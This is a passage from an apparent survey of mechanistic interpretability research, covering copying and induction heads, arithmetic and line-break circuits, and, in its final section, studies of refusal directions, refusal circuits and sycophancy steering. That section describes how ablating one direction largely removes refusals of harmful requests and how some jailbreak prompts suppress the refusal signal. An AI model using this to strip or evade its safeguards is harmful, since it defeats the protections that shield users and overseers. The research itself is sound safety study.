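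The altered model could still learn from examples. On 34 tasks that require new answers, it averaged 19.5 per cent and the ordinary model 20.6 per cent. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples and a model can copy it by luck. When the researchers chose examples that did not contain the right answer, the altered model scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary one 15.1 per cent, so part of the ordinary model's earlier score had come from copying.

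Function-vector heads also developed in the altered model and still mattered for these tasks. This weakens the idea that induction heads must form first, but doesn't refute it, because the altered model kept some ability to copy. Both models also did poorly on many of the tasks, averaging only 4 to 6 per cent on translating single words.

When Şahin and colleagues also recalculated the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens using only tokens that exact copying could not predict, the ordinary model's sudden improvement disappeared. The abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues discovered is therefore real, but it mostly reflects the model learning to copy and is poor evidence that the model gains a wider range of abilities at the same time.

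It is unclear how far this applies to current models. The largest models in the ablations by Yin and Steinhardt had about 7 billion parameters, and Şahin and colleagues trained models of up to 2.8 billion. Function-vector heads became more important relative to induction heads as models grew, which suggests that copying explains even less of learning from examples in larger models. Copying may still account for much of the benefit of a long context when the text is repetitive, such as when a model edits a code file.

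## Circuits that compare and calculate

Copying circuits consist mainly of attention heads, because the right answer is usually in the text and only has to be moved. Comparing or adding two numbers gives a result that may not be in the text, so the network has to compute it from the two values. MLP layers often do this computation, but attention heads can also make comparisons.

### Choosing a later year

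Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small usually continues with a number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced the circuit responsible. They generated sentences of this form with 120 nouns, such as "war" and "pilgrimage". Their score was the total probability of two-digit years after the start year minus the total for the rest, so it could range from −1 to 1. GPT-2 small averaged 0.817. The probabilities rise sharply just after the start year and drop 15 to 20 years later, probably because the model has learned how long wars and pilgrimages tend to last.

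Hanna and colleagues used path patching, taking replacement values from sentences whose start year ended in 01. With these values, a component that normally raises the probability of years after 1732 instead raises the probability of years after 1701, so the model makes larger errors if it relies on that component. The resulting circuit has seven attention heads and the last four of the model's 12 MLP layers (8 to 11).

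1. The heads attend from the end of the sentence to the start year and write its last two digits, 32, into the residual stream.
2. MLP 8 acts mostly through the layers after it. Patching its direct effect on the logits lowered performance by 14 per cent, while patching its effect through the other three lowered it by 39 per cent.
3. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years above 32.
4. MLP 11 raises roughly the first 50 years above 32, which limits how long the war can last.

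When only the circuit received the real sentences and the rest of the model received the 01 sentences, the score was 0.727, or nearly 90 per cent of the original. Swapping the inputs gave a score of −0.366, which means the model gave more probability to years that were too early than to valid ones.

It is less clear how the MLP layers turn 32 into a preference for higher numbers. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern to the logits, scaled by its activation. The start year changes the pattern's strength but not its shape, so it takes several neurons, whose patterns add up, to favour years above 32 in one sentence and years above 70 in another. In MLP 10, the ten most important of the 3,072 neurons together produce a rough version of greater-than, and including more neurons makes it more accurate.

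This might be a calculation or a lookup table in which the neurons have memorised the years that follow each start year. The activations entering the MLP layers are ordered by start year, as a calculation might require, but removing the dimensions that contain this order had little effect on the model's performance.

Tests on other prompts were also mixed. The circuit recovered 98.8 per cent of performance on sentences of the form "started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" and 88.9 per cent on price ranges. On a list of increasing years it recovered only 67.8 per cent, which rose to 90.3 per cent when Hanna and colleagues added one more MLP layer and two more heads. The model also used the circuit on some prompts where this gave wrong answers. The correct completion of "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" is an earlier year, but the model still favoured later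 ones. On "1732 is smaller than 17", where the circuit would have helped, the model relied on other components and repeated 32. Hanna and colleagues concluded that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability.

The circuit looks more like a lookup table when researchers describe it with learned features instead of neurons. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a study by the interpretability company Goodfire, applied cross-layer transcoders to the same task. One feature affected the answer only for start years ending in 06 to 14, and another only for the start year 1711. Some influential features hardly depended on the start year. One of them mainly promoted years above 60, so it could favour 62 even after a start year of 90. Another feature promoted even numbers after odd start years and was also active before the second half of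 pairs such as "pros and cons".

However, Goodfire chose its features from one prompt, with the start year 1711, so it is unsurprising that some were specific to numbers near 11. Combining many prompts might have given a cleaner circuit.

### When to start a new line

Emails, legal rulings and other documents often break their lines at a fixed width. To continue such a document, a model has to compute the length of the current line and the maximum line width, neither of which is given in its input. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In their main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide, the current line has 42 characters, and the next word is "aluminum". With its space and full stop, the word takes up ten characters, so it doesn't fit, and the model assigns a probability of 0.79 to a new line.

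The computation has four parts.

1. Attention heads in the first layers estimate how many characters are on the current line. Ten features represent the count, each active over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65.
2. At the end of each earlier line, similar features represent that line's length.
3. Attention heads later in the model, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the count with the line width to find how many characters remain.
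4. Later features compare the remaining space with the length of the next word and promote a new line if the word is too long.

The ten count features resemble the ten curve detectors in InceptionV1, which divide up a range of orientations in the same way. Together they trace a curve in a six-dimensional part of the residual stream, and each count has its own place on the curve. The boundary heads use this curve to make the comparison. A simplified version with a single circle shows how. Let each character correspond to a small angle θ, so that a count of *i* is the point at angle θ*i* and a width of *k* is the point at angle θ*k*. The QK part of a head can rotate one point by a fixed angle θ*d* before it compares the two. The attention score is then the cosine of the angle between them:

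$$\cos(\theta(k - i - d))$$

The head's score is highest when exactly *d* characters remain in the line. A head with *d* = 8 gives the same high score to a count of 42 in a 50-character line and a count of 72 in an 80-character line. This comparison would not work if the model stored the count and the line length as single numbers, because the head could only multiply them, and their product keeps rising as either increases.

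One head is not precise enough to determine how many characters remain. For example, one of the boundary heads gives similar outputs when 5 and 17 characters remain. The combined output of several heads with different values of *d* separates distances that produce similar outputs in a single head.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the account by replacing the part of the activations that represents the count with its average value at other counts. This changed whether the model started a new line. Removing this part strongly affected the model's predictions of new lines but had little effect on its predictions of other tokens.

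The heads in the first layer estimate the number of characters since the last line break. They multiply the number of tokens by about four, the average token length in characters, then adjust for unusually long or short tokens. Five of these heads account for 93 per cent of the variation in the true count, and 11 heads across the first two layers account for 97 per cent.

The heads find the start of the line by attending to the last line break. In records of changes to computer code, they also attend to the marker "@@", after which the count may need to start again. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction of a new line. Gurnee and colleagues then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had only a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly symbols used in code. The disruption is good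 evidence for this account because it follows from how the heads find the start of a line.

They did not work out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines, or what it does when the next word spans several tokens. It is also unclear whether other models make the comparison the same way. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar curves in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models. The largest GPT-2 model predicted only 19.7 per cent of line breaks correctly, compared with 63.8 per cent for a smaller Pythia model, so the training data probably matters more than size. But T-Tech used a single line width and did not intervene on the activations, so its results support only the counting step, not the comparison.

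### Adding on a circle

The best-understood calculation in a neural network also relies on rotation. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers trained only on modular addition. In this kind of addition, the sum starts again from 0 when it reaches a fixed number *p*, like the hours on a clock, so with *p* = 12, 9 + 5 = 2. Their main network had one layer and used *p* = 113.

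The network turns addition into rotation by mapping each number *a* to the point at angle *wa* on a circle, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p* and *k* is a whole number. It then finds the answer in three steps, which *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) calls the trigonometric algorithm.

1. The first matrix converts *a* and *b* into the coordinates of their points: cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
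2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these coordinates in pairs and combine the products to get the point for *a* + *b*:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. The output matrices compare this point with the point for every possible answer *c*:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The result contributes to the logit of *c*. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, this happens only when *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 113, that is, when *c* is the right answer.

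A smaller case is easier to follow by hand. Take *p* = 7 and *k* = 1, and add 5 and 4. The sum is 9, so the answer should be 2. The point for 5 is (−0.22, −0.97) and the point for 4 is (−0.90, −0.43). The second step gives

$$(-0.22)(-0.90) - (-0.97)(-0.43) \approx -0.22$$

$$(-0.97)(-0.90) + (-0.22)(-0.43) \approx 0.97$$

and (−0.22, 0.97) is the point for 2. The third step gives these scores:

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
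|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With 113 possible answers, a single value of *k* barely separates the right answer from its neighbours. For *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the numbers on either side score 0.998. If the network also uses *k* = 40 and adds the two scores, the right answer gets 2, its neighbours get 0.39, and the best wrong answer, three places away, gets 1.91. This widens the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one from less than 0.002 to about 0.09, and more values of *k* can widen it further. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied used between three and eight values.

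Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by examining the weights and activations and by ablating the frequencies. They also used it to explain grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later, suddenly, begins to solve new ones. The trigonometric circuit had been forming gradually before this improvement, but the memorised answers interfered with it. Performance on new sums improved sharply when training removed those answers.

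### Rival algorithms for modular addition

Zhong and colleagues (2023) called this algorithm the clock and showed that similar networks trained with different settings can learn another, which they called the pizza. The pizza averages the points for *a* and *b* instead of multiplying their coordinates. The direction of the midpoint depends on *a* + *b*, but the signal is weak when the two points are nearly opposite, because the midpoint is then close to the centre of the circle. The two algorithms can give the same answers, so a researcher would have to test for this weakness or examine the activations to tell which one a network uses.

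This counts against a strong form of universality, since the networks differ in how they work as well as in their components. But the question is not settled, because *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that one abstract algorithm covers the different solutions. Whether two networks use the same algorithm may therefore depend on how detailed the description is. Circles also appear outside transformers that predict tokens. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that an image-generating model trained on pictures of modular sums also used periodic features and the same trigonometric identities.

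*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a network trained on modular multiplication uses only a few frequencies when its activity is broken down into waves that follow exponents. The neurons also fall into clear groups. When researchers used the waves that suit addition, they found nearly every frequency and no clear pattern. Exponents work because multiplication becomes addition when each nonzero number is written as a power of the same base. For example, when *p* = 7, only remainders after division by 7 count, so 2 is 3² (9 leaves 2) and 4 is 3⁴ (81 leaves 4). Multiplying 2 by 4 means adding the exponents to get 3⁶, which leaves 1, as does 2 × 4 = 8.

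### Three accounts of arithmetic in large models

Those networks learned only modular arithmetic. A large language model learns addition alongside many other skills, and researchers disagree about the method it uses.

Nikankin and colleagues (2025) argue that a model relies on a "bag of heuristics" for arithmetic rather than a single algorithm. In this account, many MLP neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and promote the answers that fit it. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* lists several types, including neurons for results within a certain range, results with a certain remainder, patterns of digits and two identical numbers. On 36 + 59, one neuron might promote every answer from 90 to 100 and another every answer that ends in 5. The right answer, 95, receives the most support overall.

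*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposes that models place numbers on a helix, a curve shaped like a spiral staircase. A number's height on the helix gives its approximate size. If one turn covers ten numbers, then 5, 15 and 25 are directly above one another, so the angle gives the last digit. The model can then add by rotating, much as the clock algorithm does.

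Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition. One computes the approximate size of the sum and the other computes its last digit. If the first path puts 36 + 59 between 88 and 97, and the second gives a last digit of 5, the answer must be 95.

These accounts overlap. A neuron for results that end in 5 looks like a heuristic on its own, but together with the neurons for the other nine digits it could be part of a circle. Neurons for ranges could likewise make up the approximate path. Of the shared arithmetic neurons in Llama-3-8B, 596 respond to the remainder of the result and 387 to its range on sums written in symbols, and some respond to both. Gurnee and colleagues found the same ambiguity in Haiku's character counts, which they could describe equally well as ten separate features or as one curve. Labelling more neurons is therefore unlikely to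 settle the dispute.

Interventions could do more, because the accounts predict different errors.

- On the helix account, moving the representation of 36 to the place for 37 should raise the answer by one, whatever the other number is. It should also work for numbers that the researcher didn't use to find the helix. If the model has only a collection of heuristics, the effect should vary from one pair of numbers to another, depending on which heuristics apply.
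- On the account with two paths, damaging the approximate path should leave the last digit correct, giving answers such as 85 or 105 in place of 95. Damaging the path for the last digit should give near misses, such as 93 or 96.
- If the heuristics are largely independent, damaging a few of them should cause errors mainly on sums that fit their patterns. Sums that many heuristics cover should survive.

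The results could also differ between models. Even networks trained on the same modular sums can learn different algorithms, so Haiku may use two paths while another model uses a helix.

### Symbols, code and word problems

A general method for adding should work even when the same sum is written in a different form. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* compared how three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters handled arithmetic in symbols, Python code and short word problems. The models' accuracy depended on the form. Llama-3-8B solved 96.9 per cent of the multiplications in code, 75.4 per cent in symbols and 65.3 per cent in words.

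The researchers ranked the MLP neurons in the later layers separately for each format by patching their activations at the last token before the answer. They kept only the neurons that ranked highly in all three formats. For addition and subtraction, starting from the top 100 to 500 neurons in each layer, the shared neurons recovered nearly all of the model's performance. Performance dropped rapidly when the researchers removed these neurons, but changed little when they removed the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Multiplication and division needed more neurons.

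They also took problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of addition and subtraction errors and 80 to 85 per cent of multiplication errors, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

The researchers conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from the state of its neurons. The transfer test is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The copied activations came from layer 16 onwards, and probes could read the answer from the residual stream from layer 19, so some of the activations probably already contained the right answer. The test may show only that the model reads out an answer in the same way in each format. When the researchers removed neurons, they left the attention heads and earlier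 layers intact, so those tests can't show whether the model reads a sum in a story the same way as one in symbols. They cite Mamidanna and colleagues, who found that the attention heads that bring the numbers together in plain sums were not enough for code or word problems.

The shared neurons didn't always seem to do the same thing. On average, 30.6 per cent received exactly the same set of heuristic labels in all three formats, although the sets usually overlapped. Addition was the most consistent, at 53.9 per cent. Some of the disagreement may come from the labelling, because a small change in a neuron's responses can move it across the threshold for a label.

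### Sums written out in words

Models often write out their working before they answer, which gives them a different way to store intermediate results. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied how this changes during post-training, the later training that turns a model of general text into an assistant. He used three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model. The first had learned from example responses, the second had also learned from preferences between responses, and the last had also received rewards for answers that a program could check.

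Dalton tested the models on two-, four- and six-digit additions, with and without written working. Writing out the working raised the final version's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points on problems where it finished both kinds of response. The earlier versions showed no significant gain, but the earliest version's gain was not significantly different from the final version's.

Dalton found a clearer difference by giving each version of the model the working that another version had written. All three versions were more accurate with the final version's working, and they performed about equally well when given the same text. Post-training therefore seems to have improved the working the model writes more than its ability to use it.

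Dalton also looked for carries inside the model, such as the 1 carried to the tens in 36 + 59. Probes could read the carries about equally well in the earliest and final versions. He then tried to change a carry inside the model without changing the text, using pairs of problems in which the change should affect only one digit of the answer. A method that learns which part of an activation to swap produced the expected answer in 1.6 per cent of 64 pairs for the earliest version and 12.5 per cent for the final one. Directly patching the activations produced it in none. The model may spread the carry over many components, or Dalton may have intervened in the wrong places.

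The written carries had more influence. When Dalton stopped the final version from attending to the line in which it used a carry, the next digits changed no more often than when he blocked a random line. Blocking both that line and the line that computed the carry caused more disruption than blocking two random lines. The model can probably recover a carry from either line, perhaps by copying a number it has already written. But blocking both lines also affected other digits and sometimes stopped the model from finishing, so losing the carry may not explain all the disruption.

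### Networks with few connections

Researchers can also train a network whose algorithms are easier to find. Gao and colleagues (2025) trained weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are fixed at zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. An ordinary layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million weights to consider, but only 10,000 remain if each neuron keeps ten connections. Sparsity also reduces the problem of the many small weights that complicated the account of the curve detectors.

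One of their circuits closes a Python string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, and this rule is simple enough to read from the connections. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head then copies the type to the end of the string.

Sparse networks are less capable than ordinary ones. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) describes them as interpretable "at reduced capacity". Gao and colleagues found that larger sparse networks offered a better balance between capability and readable circuits, but they had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than current chatbots have. A sparse network may also learn a different algorithm from an ordinary network for the same task, just as networks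 trained on modular addition can learn either the clock or the pizza algorithm.

### When heuristics amount to an algorithm

Predicting what a circuit will do with new content is a good test of whether it uses an algorithm only if the network did not see that content in training. GPT-2 small could compare two-digit years by looking them up in a table of about a hundred rows, one for each start year, and it may have seen examples of most of them in training. The evidence for an algorithm is stronger in modular addition, because the networks solved sums that were not in their training data.

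An algorithm can be approximate. Haiku estimates the number of characters from the average length of a token, which is a heuristic. But it uses the same method for every line, and the steps are clear enough to explain why "@@" disrupts it. A model that stored a separate rule for each common phrase might count more accurately without having a general method.

A collection of heuristics may also look disordered only because researchers have not found a good description of it. The circuit for modular multiplication looked disordered until they analysed the exponents. The neurons in a large model might follow a similarly short rule, or there may be no such rule.

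A stricter test is to change an intermediate result inside the model. If a model adds 36 and 59 the way people learn to at school, changing the carry from 1 to 0 should turn 95 into 85 and leave the last digit alone. Dalton reports that no circuit found so far in a large language model can change a digit correctly, update the resulting carry and preserve the rest of the sum. This is evidence against the proposed circuits but not against every algorithm, because a model might never compute a carry and instead use two parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. To test for that, a researcher would have to change each of these results separately, over many pairs of numbers, and check that the answer changes by the predicted amount.

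## Circuits behind refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model's residual stream, they found a direction that controlled whether the model refused. Removing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses might strain the body.

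The effect appears in whole replies to many different requests, as the behavioural test requires. But a direction is a single variable, and finding one doesn't show which parts of the model compute it from a request or how later parts turn it into a refusal.

### One direction or several

Later studies found that more than one direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for cones of such directions. A cone contains every direction formed by adding several perpendicular directions in positive amounts. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controlled refusal.

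Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal. Some concerned safety, while others occurred because the model lacked an ability or the request was too vague. Each kind had its own direction in activation space, and the directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to the rest. Yet steering along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Using sparse autoencoders, they found that the kinds shared a core of refusal features, which may explain this similarity. Each kind also had further features that affected the style of the refusal. The 11 kinds therefore look more like variations of one mechanism than separate mechanisms.

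### Harmfulness and refusal

The direction that Arditi and colleagues found separates harmful requests that a model refuses from harmless requests that it answers. It could therefore represent either the harmfulness of the request or the decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

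A chat model receives each request followed by a few fixed marker tokens. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, activations at the last token of the request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last marker token grouped mainly by whether the model went on to refuse.

The researchers extracted a direction at each position and designed a question for which the two directions should push the model towards opposite answers. After a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, they asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although the same direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. The refusal direction therefore seems closer to a signal for a negative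 reply than to a judgement about the request.

A model's harmfulness signal can still lead it to refuse. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94 per cent of harmless requests, though the effect was much weaker in the other two models. But some prompts designed to get around refusals lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal often stayed high.

Zhao and colleagues report that refusal directions are similar across categories of risk. This seems to conflict with the 11 distinct directions that Joad and colleagues found, but the conflict may be small because their study included refusals unrelated to risk.

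In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested whether refusal depends on a model's wider representation of moral content, rather than on harmfulness alone. He used 42 matched pairs of requests in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and patched increasingly large parts of this representation from one request to the other. Patching larger parts changed the model's moral judgement more, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what a single harm direction produced. About three-quarters of the input that affected refusal lay outside the moral content.

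This causal result comes from one model. A comparison of four models suggested that Llama-3.1-8B does use broad moral content when it refuses, and the result for Qwen2.5-7B was unclear.

### Why a direction is not yet a circuit

Steering sets a variable from outside, so a change in the output shows that later components can respond to the new value, but not that they do so in normal use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how patching a direction can activate an otherwise dormant pathway.

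Suppose an activation has an inert part, which no later component uses, and a dormant part, which could change the output but is 0 on both of two prompts. The inert part is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B. A direction that weights the two parts equally has a value of about 0.71 on A and −0.71 on B, so it seems to distinguish the prompts. To give B the value from A, a researcher adds 1 to both parts, which changes the activation on B from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes because the dormant part is now 1, a value it has on neither prompt.

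Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in the indirect object task. A direction in one MLP layer of GPT-2 small seemed to represent the positions of the names, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They argue that directions in the residual stream, where the refusal direction lies, are less prone to the problem.

A related concern is that a direction trained to have a large effect can move the output further than the whole activation that contains it. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found that patching one such direction moved a small model's output on film reviews three times as far as patching the whole activation did. This can happen when the rest of the activation normally pushes the output the other way. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match a target effect instead of rewarding larger effects. Their experiments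 covered tasks other than refusal, but the concern is more relevant to the refusal cones, which researchers trained to control refusal, than to the direction that Arditi and colleagues found.

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced the route that steering for refusal takes through three models. At each position in a response, they compared the most likely next token with and without steering, and they used the positions where the two differed to score the edges. Between 8 and 11 per cent of the edges from the steered layer onwards were enough to recover 85 per cent of the effect. Steering vectors from three different methods used largely the same edges, even though the vectors were not very similar.

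Steering hardly depended on where attention heads attended. When Cheng and colleagues fixed the attention patterns at their unsteered values, steering performance fell by 8.83 per cent on average. Fixing the information that the heads moved reduced it by 64 per cent. Ordinary refusal might depend more on attention patterns, because the model has to locate the harmful part of a request, whereas steering adds the same vector at every position. If so, the circuit that transmits steering would be only part of the circuit that produces refusal.

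### The circuits before and after the direction

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu studied the two parts separately in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They measured the strength of the refusal direction in the residual stream at layer 15, which gives one number at each token. They then asked three questions:

1. Which earlier edges produce this value? These form the reconstruction circuit.
2. Which later edges carry a change in the value through to the response? These form the transmission circuit.
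3. If ablating earlier edges stops the model from refusing, does restoring the value alone bring refusal back?

To find the reconstruction circuit, they compared normal runs on harmful prompts with corrupted runs on the same prompts, with the refusal direction removed throughout the model. EAP-IG ranked the edges by how much each helped recover the layer-15 value. A connected circuit of 699 of the 260,956 edges had a faithfulness of 98.84 per cent and a necessity of 93.90 per cent on 64 new prompts.

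For the restoration test, the researchers used a different set, the 3,000 highest-ranked edges, which don't have to form complete paths from the input. The model normally refused 93.8 per cent of the test prompts. It refused 95.3 per cent when only these edges kept their normal activations and 20.3 per cent when the researchers ablated them.

They measured restoration by the log-odds of refusal at the end of the prompt. At 0, the model is equally likely to begin a refusal or something else, and higher values mean a refusal is more likely.

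| Condition | Average log-odds of refusal |
|---|---|
| Normal run | 4.943 |
| Three random sets of edges ablated | 4.55 to 4.70 |
| The 3,000 edges ablated | −9.734 |
| Edges ablated, refusal value restored | 4.099 |
| Edges ablated, all of layer 15 restored | 4.943 |

Ablation lowered the score by 14.677, and restoring the one value at every prompt token recovered 13.833 of that, or 94.2 per cent. Restoring all of layer 15 necessarily recovered the whole loss, because the later layers then received their normal input.

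The choice of corruption makes this result less surprising. The researchers corrupted the runs only by removing the refusal direction, so the damage probably lies mostly along that direction. Using a harmless prompt instead would also have changed the topic, the harmfulness signal and much else, and restoring one value might then have recovered less. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu therefore say that their circuit rebuilds the value after a particular intervention, and that the model may form the value differently when given a harmful request. They do not claim that all natural refusal depends on one dimension.

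The transmission circuit contains 8,000 of the 194,117 later edges. Steering against refusal throughout the prompt and response lowered the refusal rate from 98.44 to 3.13 per cent. When the steering could act only through the circuit, the rate was 9.38 per cent. When the researchers blocked the circuit, the rate returned to 98.44 per cent. Steering through a random circuit of the same size had no detectable effect. These results are strong evidence that steering acts through the transmission circuit, but ordinary refusal may use other routes too.

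They also tested whether the direction was a good place to divide the model. They joined the 699 edges to 10,000 later edges, which they had found separately from the transmission circuit, and compared the result with an equally large circuit found in one search from input to output. Faithfulness was 85.61 per cent for the joined circuit and 71.10 per cent for the single-search circuit. The model refused 90.63 per cent of harmful prompts with only the joined circuit intact, and 51.56 per cent with only the single-search circuit intact. A single search needed 21,605 edges to find a connected circuit of similar faithfulness. Dividing the search at layer 15 therefore gives a shorter description of how the model refuses, at least under this corruption.

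### The contrast with sycophancy

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu applied the same approach to sycophancy in the same model. They gave the model each question with instructions to be sycophantic and with instructions not to be, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the replies from 0 to 100. They extracted one direction from the prompts at layer 15 and another from the responses at layer 20.

On 300 questions, steering with the prompt direction closed 54.5 per cent of the gap in score between the two instructions. Steering with the response direction closed 21.0 per cent, and steering with both closed 74.9 per cent.

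Steering with the response direction still acted through a small circuit of 2,998 edges. Unrestricted steering lowered the average score from 80.2 to 38.7. Steering only through those edges lowered it to 39.4, and blocking them returned it to 80.0.

For each of the two values, the 3,000 highest-ranked earlier edges had a faithfulness of over 97 per cent, but they did not form complete paths from the input. A connected circuit needed 16,451 edges to pass the usual threshold of 85 per cent for the prompt value, and no connected circuit that the researchers tested passed it for the response value.

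| | Refusal | Sycophancy, response direction |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission circuit | 8,000 edges (4.12%), faithfulness 87% | 2,998 edges (4.27%), faithfulness 92% |
| Largest connected reconstruction circuit reported | 699 edges (0.27%), faithfulness 99% | 14,656 edges (3.11%), faithfulness 77% |
| Test of the single value | Restores 94.2% of the refusal signal lost to ablation | Accounts for 29.73% of the instruction's effect |

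The last figure comes from a more natural test than the one for refusal. In the run with the sycophantic instruction, the researchers replaced some or all of the layer-20 activations with those from the run with the opposite instruction, then measured how much this reduced the model's preference for a sycophantic answer over a normal one. Replacing only the value along the response direction removed 29.73 per cent of the instruction's effect. Replacing everything except that value removed 48.51 per cent, and replacing the whole activation removed 80.80 per cent.

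Changing the instruction also showed that the computation is spread across many edges. Ablating 50 edges lowered the average score from 80.19 to 45.87, but those edges recovered only 8.7 per cent of the difference in the response value. Even with 200,000 edges, a connected circuit from the input to that value fell short of the threshold. A few edges can therefore be important for sycophancy but far from sufficient to produce it.

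Refusal and sycophancy may differ less than the single-value tests suggest. The sycophancy test compares the effect of the value with the effect of everything that changes with the instruction, while the refusal test measures only the damage from removing one direction. A fairer comparison would replace the refusal value on a harmful prompt with its value from a closely matched harmless prompt. If this removed most of the tendency to refuse, refusal would depend more on one value than sycophancy does. The mismatch between the tests does not explain why the reconstruction circuits in the table differ so much in size, because the search for the sycophancy circuit also changed only the selected value.

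Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu acknowledge other limits. They studied only one model, and the directions depend on the data, prompt format and chosen layer. EAP-IG returns one high-scoring circuit, but others might work as well. For sycophancy, they tested the behavioural effect of the smaller connected reconstruction circuits on only eight questions.

### What feeds the decision

Several studies have looked for the components that produce refusal, but their results don't yet form a single account. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compared 36 model versions. Early attention layers did most to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. In all 18 versions trained to follow instructions, MLP layers contributed more than attention to the refusal signal that distinguishes harmful prompts, mainly in the later layers.

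*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) examined only the layers before the point where steering works best. In four models, intervening on a selected 28 to 48 per cent of the attention and MLP layers there reproduced 88 to 101 per cent of the steering effect. Attention layers did most to distinguish harmful requests, and some MLP layers worked against refusal. These results are compatible with *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* if the MLP layers that promote refusal come later. In some models, the refusal signal seems to have more than one source. In Qwen3-4B, intervening on only the layers outside the selected set still produced about a third of the effect.

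*C-ΔΘ* (2026) found a different distribution in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. EAP-IG selected MLP outputs mostly in layers 1 to 6 and in the final layer, with few in between. The selection of the final layer fits the idea that late MLP layers produce the refusal, but this doesn't explain the early layers. Those may help to recognise harmful words, or their selection may result from the choice of corrupted input.

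None of these studies traces the whole route from the words of an ordinary request, through a judgement of harmfulness, to the refusal value. A researcher could do this with pairs of requests that differ in harmfulness but little else. Patching the harmfulness signal at the end of the request would show how much of the refusal value depends on that signal and how much on other properties of the request.

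### From the end of the prompt to the whole response

The restoration test measured only how likely the model was to begin with a refusal. In the same experiment, ablating the 3,000 edges lowered the average log-odds to −9.734, or odds of about 1 in 17,000. The model still refused 20.3 per cent of the prompts when it wrote full responses. The average may hide some prompts where refusal remained likely. A score at the end of the prompt would also miss cases where the model refuses in unexpected words or starts to answer and then stops.

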